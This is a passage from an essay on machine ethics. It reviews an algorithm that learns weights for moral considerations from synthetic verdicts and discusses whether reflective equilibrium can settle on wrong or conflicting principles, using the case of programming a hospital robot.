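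The experiments used artificial data. For each run, the researchers generated a random graph of considerations with hidden weights and used it to produce 500 cases and their verdicts. The algorithm trained on 200 cases and predicted the verdicts for the other 300.

- With 50 considerations, it got about 90% of the new cases right. With 100, it still got more than 80% right.
- The researchers tried four formulas for how modifiers change weights. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% to 95.7%, even when one formula had generated the verdicts and the algorithm used another.
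- They then gave each training case up to a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced with a random one. Average accuracy stayed above 90%.
- Giving every consideration the same weight, with no learning at all, produced 62% to 73% accuracy.

The last experiment helps explain the others. The algorithm always had information about which considerations were reasons, which options they favored, and which modified others, and this structure was enough to get most cases right. Alcaraz and colleagues credit the learned weights with around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but their tables suggest 22 to 28. They propose that experts such as professional ethicists could supply the structure in practical applications, but an expert who listed the niece's hunger as a reason would already have made a moral judgment.

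Alcaraz and coauthors also point out that their system can learn from inconsistent verdicts, whereas the Andersons' GenEth requires somebody to remove the inconsistencies first. This helps when the data contain random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but it wouldn't remove a prejudice shared by all the judges. It also means that nobody has to ask why two verdicts conflict. In GenEth, having to resolve such a conflict prompts an ethicist to notice a missing distinction. They say the system isn't ready for real-world use and that they haven't tested it on real data.

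### Can a coherent set be wrong?

In the artificial experiments, a verdict was correct if it matched the hidden weights. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium has no such standard to check her judgments against, so if she starts with prejudices, she may end with a coherent theory based on them. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this objection in the 1970s, arguing that making beliefs coherent gives us no reason to accept them unless some of them were credible to begin with.

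The formal model partly supports him. Its scores depend on which sentences imply which others and on the agent's initial judgments, not on what the sentences are about. Someone who sincerely started from the judgment that robots should deceive patients could reach an equilibrium with a perfect score.

Rawls's restriction to considered judgments is a partial answer, since people often drop a prejudice when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain from it. Norman Daniels developed another answer, *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which principles also have to fit background theories, such as those about human psychology and the role of morality in society. A person who thinks patients don't mind being deceived would then have to account for evidence that they do. But someone who accepts the evidence and doesn't care whether patients mind could still hold coherent views.

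Scanlon defends reflective equilibrium by asking what else we could do. If a critic proposed relying on self-evident principles instead, we would have to decide whether they really were self-evident, and whether to keep believing them if they had terrible implications, so we would be back to comparing principles with judgments. This is a strong defense of reflective equilibrium as a way to make up one's mind, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the method carefully will end up with correct rules.

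It also doesn't show that they will end up with the same rules. Some defenders accept this and say that two people can both be justified in holding different principles, much as two doctors with different evidence can both be justified in making different diagnoses. But the doctors can pool their evidence and order another test. If two committee members who have reached P1 and P2 pool their judgments and start again from all five verdicts with equal credence in each, the model breaks the tie at random. The hospital has only one robot to program, and the two principles imply opposite instructions about the nurse.
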